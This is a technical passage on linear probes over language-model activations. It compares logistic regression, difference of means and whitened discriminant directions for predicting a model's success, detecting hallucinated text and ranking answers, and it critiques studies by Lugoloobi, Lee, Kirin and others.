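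The number of coordinates doesn't explain the difference. E5-Mistral has 4,096 and BGE-large has 1,024, but whitening's additional benefit on E5-Mistral remained after Qu used PCA to reduce its vectors to 1,024 coordinates. Qu suspects that distances between E5-Mistral's raw vectors poorly reflect their categories, but did not measure this. Whitening might help if a nearest-centroid rule does much worse than a logistic probe in a small trial, although Qu has not tested whether this holds generally.

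## Logistic probes

A logistic probe's direction is its weight vector, which an optimiser adjusts to fit the predicted probabilities of success to the labels, subject to a penalty. This doesn't require estimating class averages or a covariance matrix. Depending on the penalty and the data, the direction can be close to the difference of means δ, close to the whitened mean difference Σ⁻¹δ, or different from both.

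### The model and its loss

The probe converts an activation into a probability of success:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + wᵀh))).

The intercept b is a single number. When b + wᵀh is 0, p is 0.5; when it is 2, p is 0.88. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (α/2)‖w‖².

The first part is the cross-entropy. A success costs 0.11 if the probe gave it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probe gave it 0.1. The second part is an L2 penalty, which makes large weights costly, and α sets its strength. The gradient with respect to w is

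(1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)hᵢ + αw.

To lower the loss, the optimiser moves w against this gradient. Each success therefore adds its activation to w in proportion to 1 − p, and each failure subtracts its activation in proportion to p. The table shows 1 − p for a success at several values of b + wᵀh.

| b + wᵀh | p | Loss | Pull (1 − p) | Sensitivity p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.05 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
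| 0 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

A success far on the correct side of the boundary has almost no pull on w. One far on the wrong side pulls hard, but its pull barely changes when w changes a little, as the last column shows. The pull of examples near the boundary, where p is 0.5, changes most, so these examples most influence w's final direction. The difference of means, by contrast, weights every success equally, however easy it is to classify.

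### The intercept and class weights

Changing the intercept after fitting doesn't affect the AUC, but leaving it out of the fit can change w. If a model succeeds on 90% of questions, a probe with no intercept and w = 0 predicts 0.5 for every example, and the optimiser first moves w along 0.9μ₁ − 0.1μ₀, which equals 0.8μ₀ + 0.9δ. If the average activation is much longer than δ, this direction is mostly the average activation, which has nothing to do with success. Subtracting the overall mean from every activation before fitting makes the optimiser first move w along δ.

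Many programs can also weight the classes. With 90% successes, as here, "balanced" weights count each failure nine times as heavily as each success. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and unlimited data, this only lowers the intercept by log 9, or about 2.2. The ranking stays the same, but a question with a true 90% chance of success now gets a predicted probability of 50%. With limited data or classes of other shapes, the weights can also rotate w, which may help or hurt. The weights are therefore another setting to choose using only the training data, and the probabilities need recalibration afterwards.

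### How the probe relates to the other two directions

If the two classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the log-odds of success are exactly linear in h, with weights Σ⁻¹δ. An unpenalised logistic probe with unlimited data therefore finds the whitened mean difference. Lee and Wang's *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?* gives the formula, in which the class proportions affect only the intercept.

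A very strong penalty gives the plain difference of means instead. It holds w near zero, where the fitted intercept makes every prediction equal to π, the share of successes. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then

(1/n) Σᵢ (π − yᵢ)hᵢ = π[πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀] − πμ₁
= −π(1 − π)δ.

Adding αw and setting the sum to zero gives w = π(1 − π)δ/α, which has the same orientation as δ.

For slightly weaker penalties, a quadratic approximation of the loss around w = 0 gives the ridge direction (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹δ, where λ = α/(π(1 − π)) and covariances are computed by dividing by n. A strongly penalised logistic probe therefore has nearly the same direction as a whitened mean difference with a large ridge.

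The two directions differ when the penalty is weak and some direction separates the training data perfectly, which is almost always possible when there are fewer examples than coordinates. Doubling a separating w lowers the cross-entropy, so without a penalty there is no best w. As the penalty vanishes, w grows without limit and the loss depends more and more on the examples closest to the boundary. Its direction approaches the *maximum-margin* direction, which leaves the widest empty strip between the classes. Sadeghi and Becker give this as a reason why their results for ridge directions may not apply to trained logistic probes.

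The six activations used earlier to compute a difference of means show the whole range. The successes were (4, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2), the failures were (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1), and δ was (2, 1). The table gives the ratio of the first entry to the second for each fitted direction.

| Penalty α | Logistic probe | Ridge direction with λ = 4α |
|---|---|---|
| very strong | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
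| 0.1 | 1.30 | 1.27 |
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| vanishing | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The maximum-margin direction is (1, 1). Each success has coordinates that sum to 5, and the nearest failure, (2, 1), has coordinates that sum to 3. Moving the other two failures slightly would not change this direction, but it would change δ and Σ⁻¹δ.

### What the probe loses and gains against discriminant analysis

In statistics, estimating the averages and the covariance and computing Σ⁻¹δ is called linear discriminant analysis. When its Gaussian model holds, it uses labelled data more efficiently than logistic regression. Efron (1975) calculated how quickly each method's error rate approaches the lowest possible rate as the sample grows, and found that logistic regression was typically between one half and two thirds as effective.

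Lee and Wang reproduce his figures for equally common classes. In the table, D is again the highest possible d′. The last column follows from the efficiency, because both methods' excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

| D | Best possible AUC | Efficiency of logistic regression | Examples needed, relative to discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.995 | 1.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.856 | 0.968 | 1.03 |
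| 2 | 0.921 | 0.899 | 1.11 |
| 2.5 | 0.961 | 0.786 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.641 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.343 | 2.9 |

Logistic regression becomes less efficient relative to discriminant analysis as the classes move apart, because more examples lie far from the boundary. Discriminant analysis still uses these examples to estimate the averages and the covariance, while logistic regression gets little information from them. Unequal class sizes reduce the relative efficiency further. With D = 3 and many coordinates, it falls from 0.641 for equal classes to 0.511 when 90% of the examples are successes.

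For predicting success, logistic regression is probably only slightly less efficient than discriminant analysis. Held-out AUCs are mostly below 0.9, and if the best possible AUC is not much higher, logistic regression needs only about a tenth more examples to match discriminant analysis. Even when logistic regression is much less efficient, the difference in error can be small. With D = 3, 100 coordinates and 10,000 examples, the large-sample formula gives error rates of 6.8% for discriminant analysis and 6.9% for logistic regression. Neither calculation covers probes with fewer examples than coordinates, where the choice of ridge or penalty matters far more.

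Logistic regression has an advantage over discriminant analysis when the Gaussian model fails, because it assumes only that the log-odds are linear, which can be true of many other distributions. It is also less sensitive to extreme activations. As Lee and Wang note, discriminant analysis gives the same direction as a least-squares fit to labels of 1 and −1. A success with a predicted value of 5 has a squared error of (1 − 5)² = 16, the same as one with a value of −3, so the fit shifts to reduce the error on examples that are "too correct". In logistic regression, successes with log-odds of 5 and −3 have losses of 0.007 and 3.05.

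Some failures of the Gaussian model don't harm ranking. Lee and Wang analyse a case where the covariance of one class is a multiple of the other's. The best linear rule still uses Σ⁻¹δ and only the threshold changes, so the AUC doesn't fall.

According to *The effect of errors in diagnosis and measurement*, wrong labels and measurement errors also improve logistic regression's performance relative to discriminant analysis, although they make both methods less efficient. Success labels based on one random attempt are noisy in a similar way.

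### Fitting a probe in practice

Most researchers first standardise the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training data. Without this step, the penalty falls more heavily on coordinates that vary little, because they need larger weights to affect the score. After standardising, equal weights have equal effects on the spread of the score.

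In the earlier example, with δ = (2, 1) and within-class variances of 9 and 0.25, a very strong penalty on raw activations gives the direction (2, 1), with an AUC of 0.72. After standardising, the same penalty gives δⱼ divided by the total variance of coordinate j, which is (0.2, 2) in raw coordinates, and the AUC rises to 0.93. This is diagonal whitening, except that it uses total instead of within-class variance. Standardising can also hurt by amplifying noise. With the same within-class variances, if the true δ is (2, 0) and the estimate is (2, 0.2), standardising lowers the AUC from 0.68 to 0.65.

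The fitted weights v then apply to standardised activations. For raw activations, divide each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate:

wⱼ = vⱼ/sⱼ, with intercept b − Σⱼ vⱼmⱼ/sⱼ,

where mⱼ and sⱼ are the training mean and standard deviation. With v = (1, 1) and standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, the raw direction is (0.33, 2). Skipping this step gives wrong rankings on raw activations and misleading angles with δ.

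Researchers can choose the penalty by cross-validation within the training data. The grid of candidate values should span several powers of ten and be extended if the best value lies at either end. Penalty settings don't transfer directly between studies because programs define them differently. The Python library scikit-learn uses C = 1/(αn), where n is the number of examples, so doubling n at a fixed C halves α.

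The optimiser also has to converge. With a penalty, the loss has a single minimum, where the gradient is zero, and once the optimiser reaches it, more steps should not change the ranking. This can take very many steps when the penalty is weak and the data are separable. Gradient descent from w = 0 with a fitted intercept starts along δ, so stopping early has an effect similar to a stronger penalty. Adam, a common optimiser, instead starts by moving every weight by the same amount, up or down, regardless of the size of the gap in that coordinate.

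### Predicting success on mathematics and code

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained logistic probes to predict success on mathematics and programming problems before the model had written anything. They used three general or mathematical Qwen2.5 models, two Qwen2.5 models for code, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The labels indicated whether the greedy answer or the majority of five answers was right for mathematics, and whether at least one of five programs was correct for code.

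The researchers read activations at the last few positions of the prompt, which contain the formatting that ends the user's message and opens the model's reply. They fitted a probe without an intercept for every combination of layer, position and penalty, with eight penalties from 0.001 to 10,000. They used a fifth of the training problems as a validation set, picked the combination that did best on it, and scored that combination once on the test set. For the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on MATH, a set of competition problems, they chose layer 21 and the fifth position from the end, which gave an AUC of 0.891 on the validation set and 0.846 on the test set.

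They compared the probe with three other predictors:

- a small neural network with 256 hidden units (an MLP), reading the same activations
- a linear model on TF-IDF features, which count the words in the question and give less weight to words that appear in many questions
- a model that uses only the number of words in the question

The mathematics rows average the AUCs on MATH, GSM8K and the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a difficult school competition. The code rows use LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

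| Label | Model | Logistic probe | MLP | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Greedy | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Greedy | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Majority of 5 | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Majority of 5 | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Majority of 5 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
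| Majority of 5 | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Code, Pass@5 | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Code, Pass@5 | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Code, Pass@5 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The AIME problems strongly affect these averages. Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B solved two of the 30 with greedy decoding, where the AUC was 0.911, and five by majority vote, where it was 0.712. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that greedy success is easier to predict because the label is less noisy, but on the 5,000 MATH test problems the AUCs were almost identical, at 0.837 for greedy decoding and 0.838 for majority vote. The general 1.5-billion-parameter model solved no AIME problems greedily, so it has no AUC on that set, and its average of 0.68 is hard to compare with the others.

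The researchers also suggest that their probes discriminate better on reasoning tasks than the difference of means did in the study by Moreno Cencerrado's group. They describe the difference of means as unsupervised, but it also used success labels. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

### The fall with longer reasoning

As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort rose from low to high, the probe's average AUC for majority success fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder for a linear probe to predict from the prompt. The trend is less uniform across the individual test sets. The numbers of failures can be calculated from the reported success rates.

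| Test set | Low | Medium | High | Failures at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | about 400 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | about 74 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 2 |
| Average of the three | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 | |
| AMC, not in the average | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 | about 485 |

AIME accounts for about four fifths of the fall in the average AUC, while the AUC on MATH didn't fall. AIME has two failures at high effort, so its AUC there has a standard error of roughly 0.22.

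The small neural network averaged 0.76 at high effort and seemed to recover much of the lost signal. Its advantage over the logistic probe, which Lugoloobi and colleagues take as evidence that the signal becomes less linear, comes entirely from AIME, where the network scored 0.858. It scored 0.823 on MATH and 0.610 on GSM8K, both lower than the logistic probe.

The best evidence for a real decline comes from the 2,975 test problems from the AMC, another school competition, where the AUC fell by 0.10, with standard errors of about 0.01. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that the activations contain less information about any given problem, because longer reasoning also changes which problems the model fails, so the probe has to predict a different set of failures at each level of effort.

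### Human and model difficulty

The AMC problems also have difficulty ratings based on how students performed. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear regressions with an L2 penalty on the same activations to predict either these ratings or the model's success rate. They measured the rank correlation between predictions and true values, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing.

| Predicted quantity | Activations | TF-IDF | Length |
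|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students | 0.83–0.87 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.15 |
| Success rate of the model | 0.40–0.64 | 0.25–0.47 | 0.19–0.30 |

In every model, difficulty for students was easier to predict than the model's own success rate. This may be partly because the success rates are noisier, since GPT-OSS-20B had only five attempts per problem. At high effort it solved 84% of the problems by majority vote, so many success rates must have been tied at or near 1, which limits the correlation.

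Difficulty for the model differs from difficulty for students. As reasoning effort increased, the correlation between the probe's predicted model difficulty and student difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. At every level of effort, the probe predicted majority success better than the students' ratings did. The probe therefore uses information beyond human difficulty, but that information may not be specific to one model, since problems that are unusually easy for GPT-OSS-20B may also be easy for other language models. Testing this would require predicting one model's success with a probe trained on another model's success, or comparing questions that only one of the two models gets right, as Kadavath's group did.

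### Probabilities for routing

Lugoloobi and colleagues also used the probes to send each problem to one of five options: two smaller models and GPT-OSS-20B at each of its three levels of effort. Their rule picks the option with the highest predicted probability of success minus a multiple of its cost. This requires scores that are comparable across probes, which a high AUC doesn't guarantee. The researchers therefore applied Platt scaling, which fits a one-variable logistic regression from probe score to success on the validation data.

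On MATH, the router got 92.1% of problems right for $12.56, compared with 92.0% for $40.00 when GPT-OSS-20B answered everything at high effort. This saving of about 70% comes from a point on a curve traced on the test problems, so someone who has to fix the trade-off between cost and accuracy in advance may save less. On GSM8K, the router cost slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model alone ($0.47 compared with $0.43) for the same 94.5% accuracy.

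### How much the text alone predicts

A probe can predict success well using only information that is visible in the question. TF-IDF had a higher AUC than the logistic probe for the DeepSeek-R1 model on code, and came within 0.06 of it for both Qwen2.5 code models. On MATH, which has the largest test set, the probes for the two Qwen2.5-Math models and GPT-OSS-20B beat TF-IDF by 0.06 to 0.08. The lead on GSM8K was usually larger, up to 0.24. Word counts are probably less useful for predicting difficulty there, because nearly all the problems are short everyday stories.

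TF-IDF is also a weak text baseline because it ignores word order. In Moreno Cencerrado's study, the assessors used a stronger representation of the text and usually outperformed the difference of means on trivia questions. Lugoloobi's group didn't test such a baseline, so their probes' lead over text is an upper estimate.

Kirin compared a logistic probe with text classifiers on logic puzzles, giving each predictor only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning. On the first set of puzzles, the probe had an AUC of 0.758, TF-IDF had 0.641, and a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model designed to analyze text rather than generate it, had 0.770. When Kirin graded each attempt by the first final answer it stated instead of the last, DeBERTa's AUC fell to 0.523, while the probe's rose slightly to 0.777.

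On a second set, TF-IDF on the text also did about as well as the probe at comparing attempts at the same puzzle. The probe ranked the correct attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs, and TF-IDF did so in 75%. Both may have picked up signs that the model was about to answer too soon, since the correct attempt stated its answer later in 78% of all 237 pairs in that set. The activations are still convenient for making this prediction, but the result gives little reason to think that they contain anything the text doesn't.

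To combine a text baseline with activations in one probe, Kirin first used PCA to compress 24,576 activation coordinates together with a handful of simple features such as length and token probability. In one dataset the simple features kept 0.011% of the weight, so the combined probe was effectively a probe on activations alone. Kirin then compressed only the activations and added the other features afterwards. With this correction, proof depth and prompt length alone reached an AUC of 0.686 on the first set of puzzles, much closer to the probe's 0.758 than the original baseline's 0.515 was.

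### Ranking probes

A ranking probe learns from pairs of answers to the same question. If A is the better answer and B the worse one, the loss for the pair is

log(1 + exp(−wᵀ(h_A − h_B))).

This is the logistic loss with the activation replaced by a difference between two activations. Suppose the better and worse answers to one question have activations (5, 2) and (5, 1), and those to another have (1, 3) and (1, 1). The differences are (0, 1) and (0, 2). The first coordinate is zero in both because it differs only between questions. At w = 0 the loss falls fastest along the average difference, so a very strong penalty, which keeps w near 0, gives the within-question difference of means that Armstrong's group computed from multiple-choice options.

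The score of a pair is wᵀh_A − wᵀh_B, so a ranking probe still assigns one score to each answer and can rank any number of them. Like the within-question difference of means, it can't be trained at the end of the prompt, where every difference is zero.

A ranking probe should have no intercept, because an intercept alone can fit the labels if the better answer always comes first in the training pairs. Non-linear scorers that read both answers together can also depend on answer order. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes one such scorer, trained to identify which of two replies a person preferred. The scorer was right 94.9% of the time when the preferred reply came first and 19.2% when it came second. Averaging its outputs over both orders gave 64.7% accuracy.

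In the same study, Kirin measured how much training on differences helps by fitting one logistic regression to the differences within 32,000 pairs of replies and another to the 64,000 single replies, each labelled as preferred or rejected. On 8,000 new pairs, the first ranked 61.5% correctly and the second 60.8%, a gap of 0.7 percentage points (95% interval −0.2 to 1.7). Both have the form wᵀh and differ only in training, so similar results aren't surprising. A small non-linear network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9%.

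Training on pairs might help more when questions differ greatly in difficulty, because much of what a probe learns from single attempts could be how to tell easy questions from hard ones. This can't be tested on human preference data, since every conversation has exactly one preferred and one rejected reply.

In the looped-model study, Kirin trained ranking probes on candidate answers from five domains. Many of the wrong candidates were deliberately corrupted versions of better ones, so the labels reflect the quality of supplied answers. The model, Ouro, applies the same 48 layers four times, in passes called loops. Kirin measured how often the highest-scoring candidate was among the best in its group, which would happen 28% of the time by chance.

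| Layer | Loop 1 | Later loops |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40% | 63% at loop 3 |
| 16 | 43% | 61% at loop 3 |
| 36 | not reported | 64% at loop 4 |

Choosing the longest candidate was right 26% of the time, so length doesn't explain the result. But probes trained on shuffled labels scored 33% to 42%, and Kirin couldn't explain why they exceeded chance. At layer 8 in the first loop, the real probe was only 6 percentage points better than its shuffled control. The probes were trained for only 60 Adam steps, which may have been too few to fit the weaker signal in the first loop.

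Kirin also used these probes to predict which of Ouro's own sampled answers were correct. The AUCs were between 0.35 and 0.48, no better than guessing. The test covered only 16 questions, but it gives no support for using a ranking probe trained on constructed errors to choose among a model's own answers.

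## The three methods compared on the same data

AUCs from studies that fit only one of the three methods are a poor guide to which method is better, because the studies also differ in model, prompt and test questions. In the most detailed comparison on the same activations and labels, Lee and colleagues found that a penalised logistic probe did best, the difference of means δ did much worse, and shrinkage-whitened δ fell in between. But their labels mark supplied text as factual or hallucinated. Nobody seems to have compared all three methods at predicting a model's own success.

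### A fair comparison, step by step

1. Store the activations once, from one layer and token position, and use them for every method.
2. Divide the problems into outer folds, keeping all attempts at a problem together, and use the same folds for every method.
3. If the activations need standardising, compute the means and standard deviations on the training folds only, and apply the same ones for every method.
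4. Tune the ridge λ of the whitened direction and the penalty α of the logistic probe by cross-validation within the training folds. δ has nothing to tune.
5. Score the held-out problems, compute an AUC for each fold and average them.
6. Resample the problems, recompute every method's AUC on the same draws, and report an interval for each difference.
7. Repeat everything with smaller training sets to get a learning curve.

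Comparing all three methods at the same layer tests only how each computes its direction. If the layer is chosen separately for each method, using only the training data, the comparison covers the whole procedure, which is closer to how people use these methods. Choosing the layer where one method does best and testing the others there favours that method.

The choice in step 3 changes what δ means. Computing δ on standardised activations is equivalent to diagonal whitening, so a study should report δ both with and without standardising.

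In step 4, the values tried for λ and α should go high enough that both directions are practically equal to δ, so that tuning can select δ when it is the best choice. If a tuned method still does much worse than δ, the tuning is probably too noisy. Kirin tuned both the number of principal components and the penalty by five-fold cross-validation, with all texts from one question in the same fold, and used identical resamples for paired comparisons. Baselines should be fitted and tuned just as carefully. Di Cicco fitted the prompt-length baseline on the same 50 splits as the probe and tuned its penalty in the same way.

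For the learning curve, every method should get the same random subsets, with several repeats at each size, such as the ten that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used. The tuning also has to be repeated at each size, because a curve with a fixed C in scikit-learn mixes the effect of more data with the effect of a weaker penalty. On standardised activations with balanced classes, a C of 0.001 corresponds roughly to a ridge of 4,000/n, which is 20 times the average variance with 200 examples but equal to it with 4,000.

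### Factual and hallucinated answers

Lee and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on paired factual and hallucinated texts from TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogue replies, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. They took the activation at the last token. The table gives AUCs averaged over the three models, calculated from the published figures. For the two methods that use a full covariance matrix, the paper gives only the overall average.

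| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.818 | 0.866 | 0.817 | 0.834 |
| Shrinkage LDA (whitened δ with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage) | | | | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.919 | 0.929 | 0.936 | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| Full whitening, then L2-penalised logistic regression | | | | 0.790 |
| Training examples per fold | 3,308 | 16,000 | 4,678 | |

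The penalised probe had a higher AUC than δ in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.088 to 0.156. The standard error of an AUC on TruthfulQA is about 0.006, so sampling error can't explain these differences.

The design somewhat favours the logistic probe. The researchers appear to have chosen the layer where logistic regression did best. They also describe their folds as balanced by label but don't mention keeping answers to the same question in one fold. TruthfulQA lists several similarly worded correct answers to many questions, so a test answer may closely resemble a training answer with the same label. A logistic probe, with thousands of weights to fit, can probably benefit from this more than δ can. But Sadeghi and Becker kept answers to the same question together and still found that plain δ did much worse than a well-chosen ridge, so most of the gap is probably real.

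Correcting δ for the covariance with shrinkage LDA raised the average AUC by 0.086. Lee and colleagues describe this as about 73% of the gap between δ and the penalised probe. That share depends on the scale, because AUC has less room to rise as it approaches 1. The Gaussian formula converts the three average AUCs to d′ values of 1.37 for δ, 1.99 for shrinkage LDA and 2.35 for the probe, so shrinkage LDA closes 63% of the gap in d′.

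It isn't clear which version of δ the 0.834 describes. The paper calls it the raw mean difference, but its tables label it "Fisher", which usually means the whitened direction. The paper also says that all methods used standardised activations. If this δ did too, it is already diagonally whitened, and the gain of 0.086 comes from correcting for correlations between coordinates. A separate table lists a mean-difference probe with an AUC of 0.893 on TruthfulQA, where the δ in the main comparison averages 0.818. Different preprocessing could explain the gap, which the paper doesn't discuss. With the higher figure, the penalised probe's lead on TruthfulQA would be 0.047 instead of 0.122.

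The researchers suggest two reasons for the remaining gap of 0.032 between shrinkage LDA and the penalised logistic probe: the activations aren't Gaussian, or the L2 penalty acts as a kind of feature selection. A difference in the amount of shrinkage could also explain it. Their logistic probe used C = 0.001, which corresponds to a ridge of about 1.2 times the average variance on TruthfulQA, 0.9 on FaithDial and 0.25 on HaluEval. The Ledoit–Wolf formula may have given a much smaller ridge. If nearly all the variation lies in k equally important directions, the formula gives a γ of roughly k/n. With k = 40, for illustration, γ on TruthfulQA would be 0.012, and the ridge would be about a hundredth of the logistic probe's.

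Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness direction for Llama 3.1 8B, computed with a ridge near the average variance, had an AUC of 0.960, compared with 0.937 for the penalised probe in this study. The data splits and layers were different, but the result suggests that a whitened direction with a tuned ridge might match the logistic probe.

Adding a penalty to the logistic probe raised its AUC by about 0.02 on TruthfulQA and FaithDial and by 0.03 on HaluEval. TruthfulQA and FaithDial have so few training examples that some direction in 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions almost certainly separates the two classes perfectly. Without a penalty, the fit then moves towards the maximum-margin direction. It's surprising that HaluEval, the largest dataset, benefited most. One possible reason is that its 16,000 examples are close to the point where perfect separation stops being possible, and unpenalised fits tend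 to be least stable near that point.

The size of this benefit is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 0.950 for unpenalised logistic regression, which would leave a gain of only 0.002. The higher figure could come from an optimiser that stopped before converging, since stopping early acts like a penalty. In a separate test on instruction-tuned models, strengthening the penalty from C = 1 to C = 0.001 raised the AUC from 0.935 to 0.957.

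**Full whitening before the regression.** This seems similar to shrinkage LDA, but its AUC was 0.130 lower, and even δ did better. The reason is that the penalty comes too late. After whitening, the mean difference is Σ̂^(−1/2)δ and every direction has a variance of 1. A ridge then divides every component by the same number:

(I + λI)⁻¹Σ̂^(−1/2)δ = Σ̂^(−1/2)δ / (1 + λ).

If the activations are whitened first, the regularised mean difference, converted back to raw activations, is Σ̂⁻¹δ/(1 + λ), which points in the same direction as the fully whitened mean difference for every λ. A strongly penalised logistic probe behaves almost the same way, because whitening makes all the variances equal and the penalty can no longer shrink low-variance directions more than others.

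Shrinkage LDA adds the ridge to the covariance before inverting it. In the earlier example with an estimated δ of (2, 0.2), whitening first gives the uninformative coordinate 3.6 times the weight of the useful one, no matter how large the later penalty is. Adding a ridge of 4.6 before inverting lowers the ratio to 0.28.

The results behind the 0.790 average may also differ greatly between datasets. If the best possible d′ is 2.5 and there are 4,096 coordinates, the earlier approximation for an estimated covariance gives full whitening an AUC of about 0.69 with FaithDial's training set and 0.92 with HaluEval's. TruthfulQA has fewer examples than there are coordinates, so Σ̂ has no inverse and the result depends on how the software handles variances of zero.

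### Fewer labelled examples

Lee and colleagues also varied the number of labelled examples, comparing full logistic regression with partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA). PLS-DA reduces the activations to a few components before classifying, so a classifier on three components has three weights to fit instead of about 4,000. The first component points along δ, and each later one covaries as strongly as possible with the part of the label that the earlier ones don't explain.

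With 200 examples or fewer, PLS-DA with three components had a higher AUC than full logistic regression. With 500 or more, full logistic regression did better. With all the data, PLS-DA with five components reached 0.941, so a few well-chosen dimensions contained nearly all the signal. The learning curve doesn't include δ or shrinkage LDA, so it can't show how many examples either needs to beat the other. If the researchers kept C at 0.001 throughout, the penalty could have been too strong for the small samples, which could partly explain the crossover.

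*The Confidence Manifold* found a different pattern using correct and incorrect answers from a dataset. On Qwen2-7B, the AUC of its nearest-centroid rule was within 0.005 of logistic regression's with up to 100 labels. With 200 or more labels, the nearest-centroid rule was ahead by 0.012 to 0.015, and with 400 it reached 0.907, compared with 0.894 for logistic regression. On GPT-2, the nearest-centroid rule's AUC was 0.60 with 5 labels, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100.

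That study concludes that methods which model the covariance add nothing, but it applied the centroid rule after projecting the activations onto a few dimensions that covary with the label. This projection removes most of the noise that whitening would otherwise correct. The two studies are therefore compatible, because a difference of means can do well after a good projection and badly on the full activations.

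### Labels where δ keeps up

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) compared δ with a logistic probe in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, using medical exam questions paired with a right or wrong answer. They tested four models, trained both methods on the same 400 facts and read the same layer. The two methods performed about equally well, and a small neural network did not do meaningfully better.

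The prompt may explain why δ did so well here. It ended with a yes-or-no question about whether the answer was medically correct, and the researchers read the activation at that point. The model's probability of answering "yes" predicted correctness as well as the probe did. The upcoming yes-or-no answer probably accounts for much of the variation in these activations, which makes its direction easy to find from two averages. The logistic probe also used C = 1, a much weaker penalty than the one that worked best for Lee and colleagues, so it might have outperformed δ with better tuning.

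Easy labels can also hide differences between methods. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares the three methods on labels for concepts in text, using 400 training examples and 2,048 to 2,560 coordinates. LDA had an average AUC of 0.997, and its median lead over δ was only 0.008. The lead was 0.002 on 54 easy cases but 0.117 on 22 hard ones. Logistic regression gave nearly the same results as LDA and had an AUC of exactly 1 in 67% of cases, compared with 17% for δ. Counting how often each method wins is not very informative when so many AUCs are near the maximum.

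Results can also vary between datasets with the same label. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) separates rhetorical questions from ones that ask for information. On one dataset, logistic regression consistently beat δ over a wide range of layers, with AUCs up to about 0.9. On another, it was only slightly better. A probe with a hinge loss, which ignores examples that are safely on the correct side of the boundary, performed almost identically to logistic regression on both.

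### What happens after removing δ

Lee and colleagues argue that a single mean shift dominates the hallucination signal. As evidence, they report that the AUC fell to 0.499 when they projected δ out of the activations. But this would happen with any label, including a random one.

Projecting out the mean difference δ gives both classes the same average in the training data. The gradient of the logistic loss at w = 0 is proportional to the difference between these averages, so it is zero. Because the loss is convex, w = 0 is the best fit. The logistic probe therefore gives every example the same score, and its AUC is 0.5 on both training and test data.

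In *LEACE*, a study of erasing concepts from model activations, Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that the classes have equal averages if and only if no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction, for any convex loss. They note that an existing erasure method that projects out the mean difference has this guarantee. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a logistic probe refitted after such an erasure has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data by construction.

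The fall to chance doesn't show that there is only one signal, because two classes have only one mean difference, however many separate signals contribute to it. Suppose five uncorrelated coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 and a gap of 1 between the class means. Together they give an AUC of 0.943. The mean difference δ is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and projecting it out makes the class means equal, so a refitted probe falls to an AUC of 0.5.

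Directions without any mean difference can also improve prediction when combined with δ. In the earlier example of two coordinates with a correlation of 0.9, only the first had a gap, but using the second as well raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.95. A linear probe on the second coordinate alone would perform at chance. In the study, adding four dimensions from the remaining activations to δ raised the AUC from 0.834 to 0.891, although a linear probe on the remaining activations alone was at chance.

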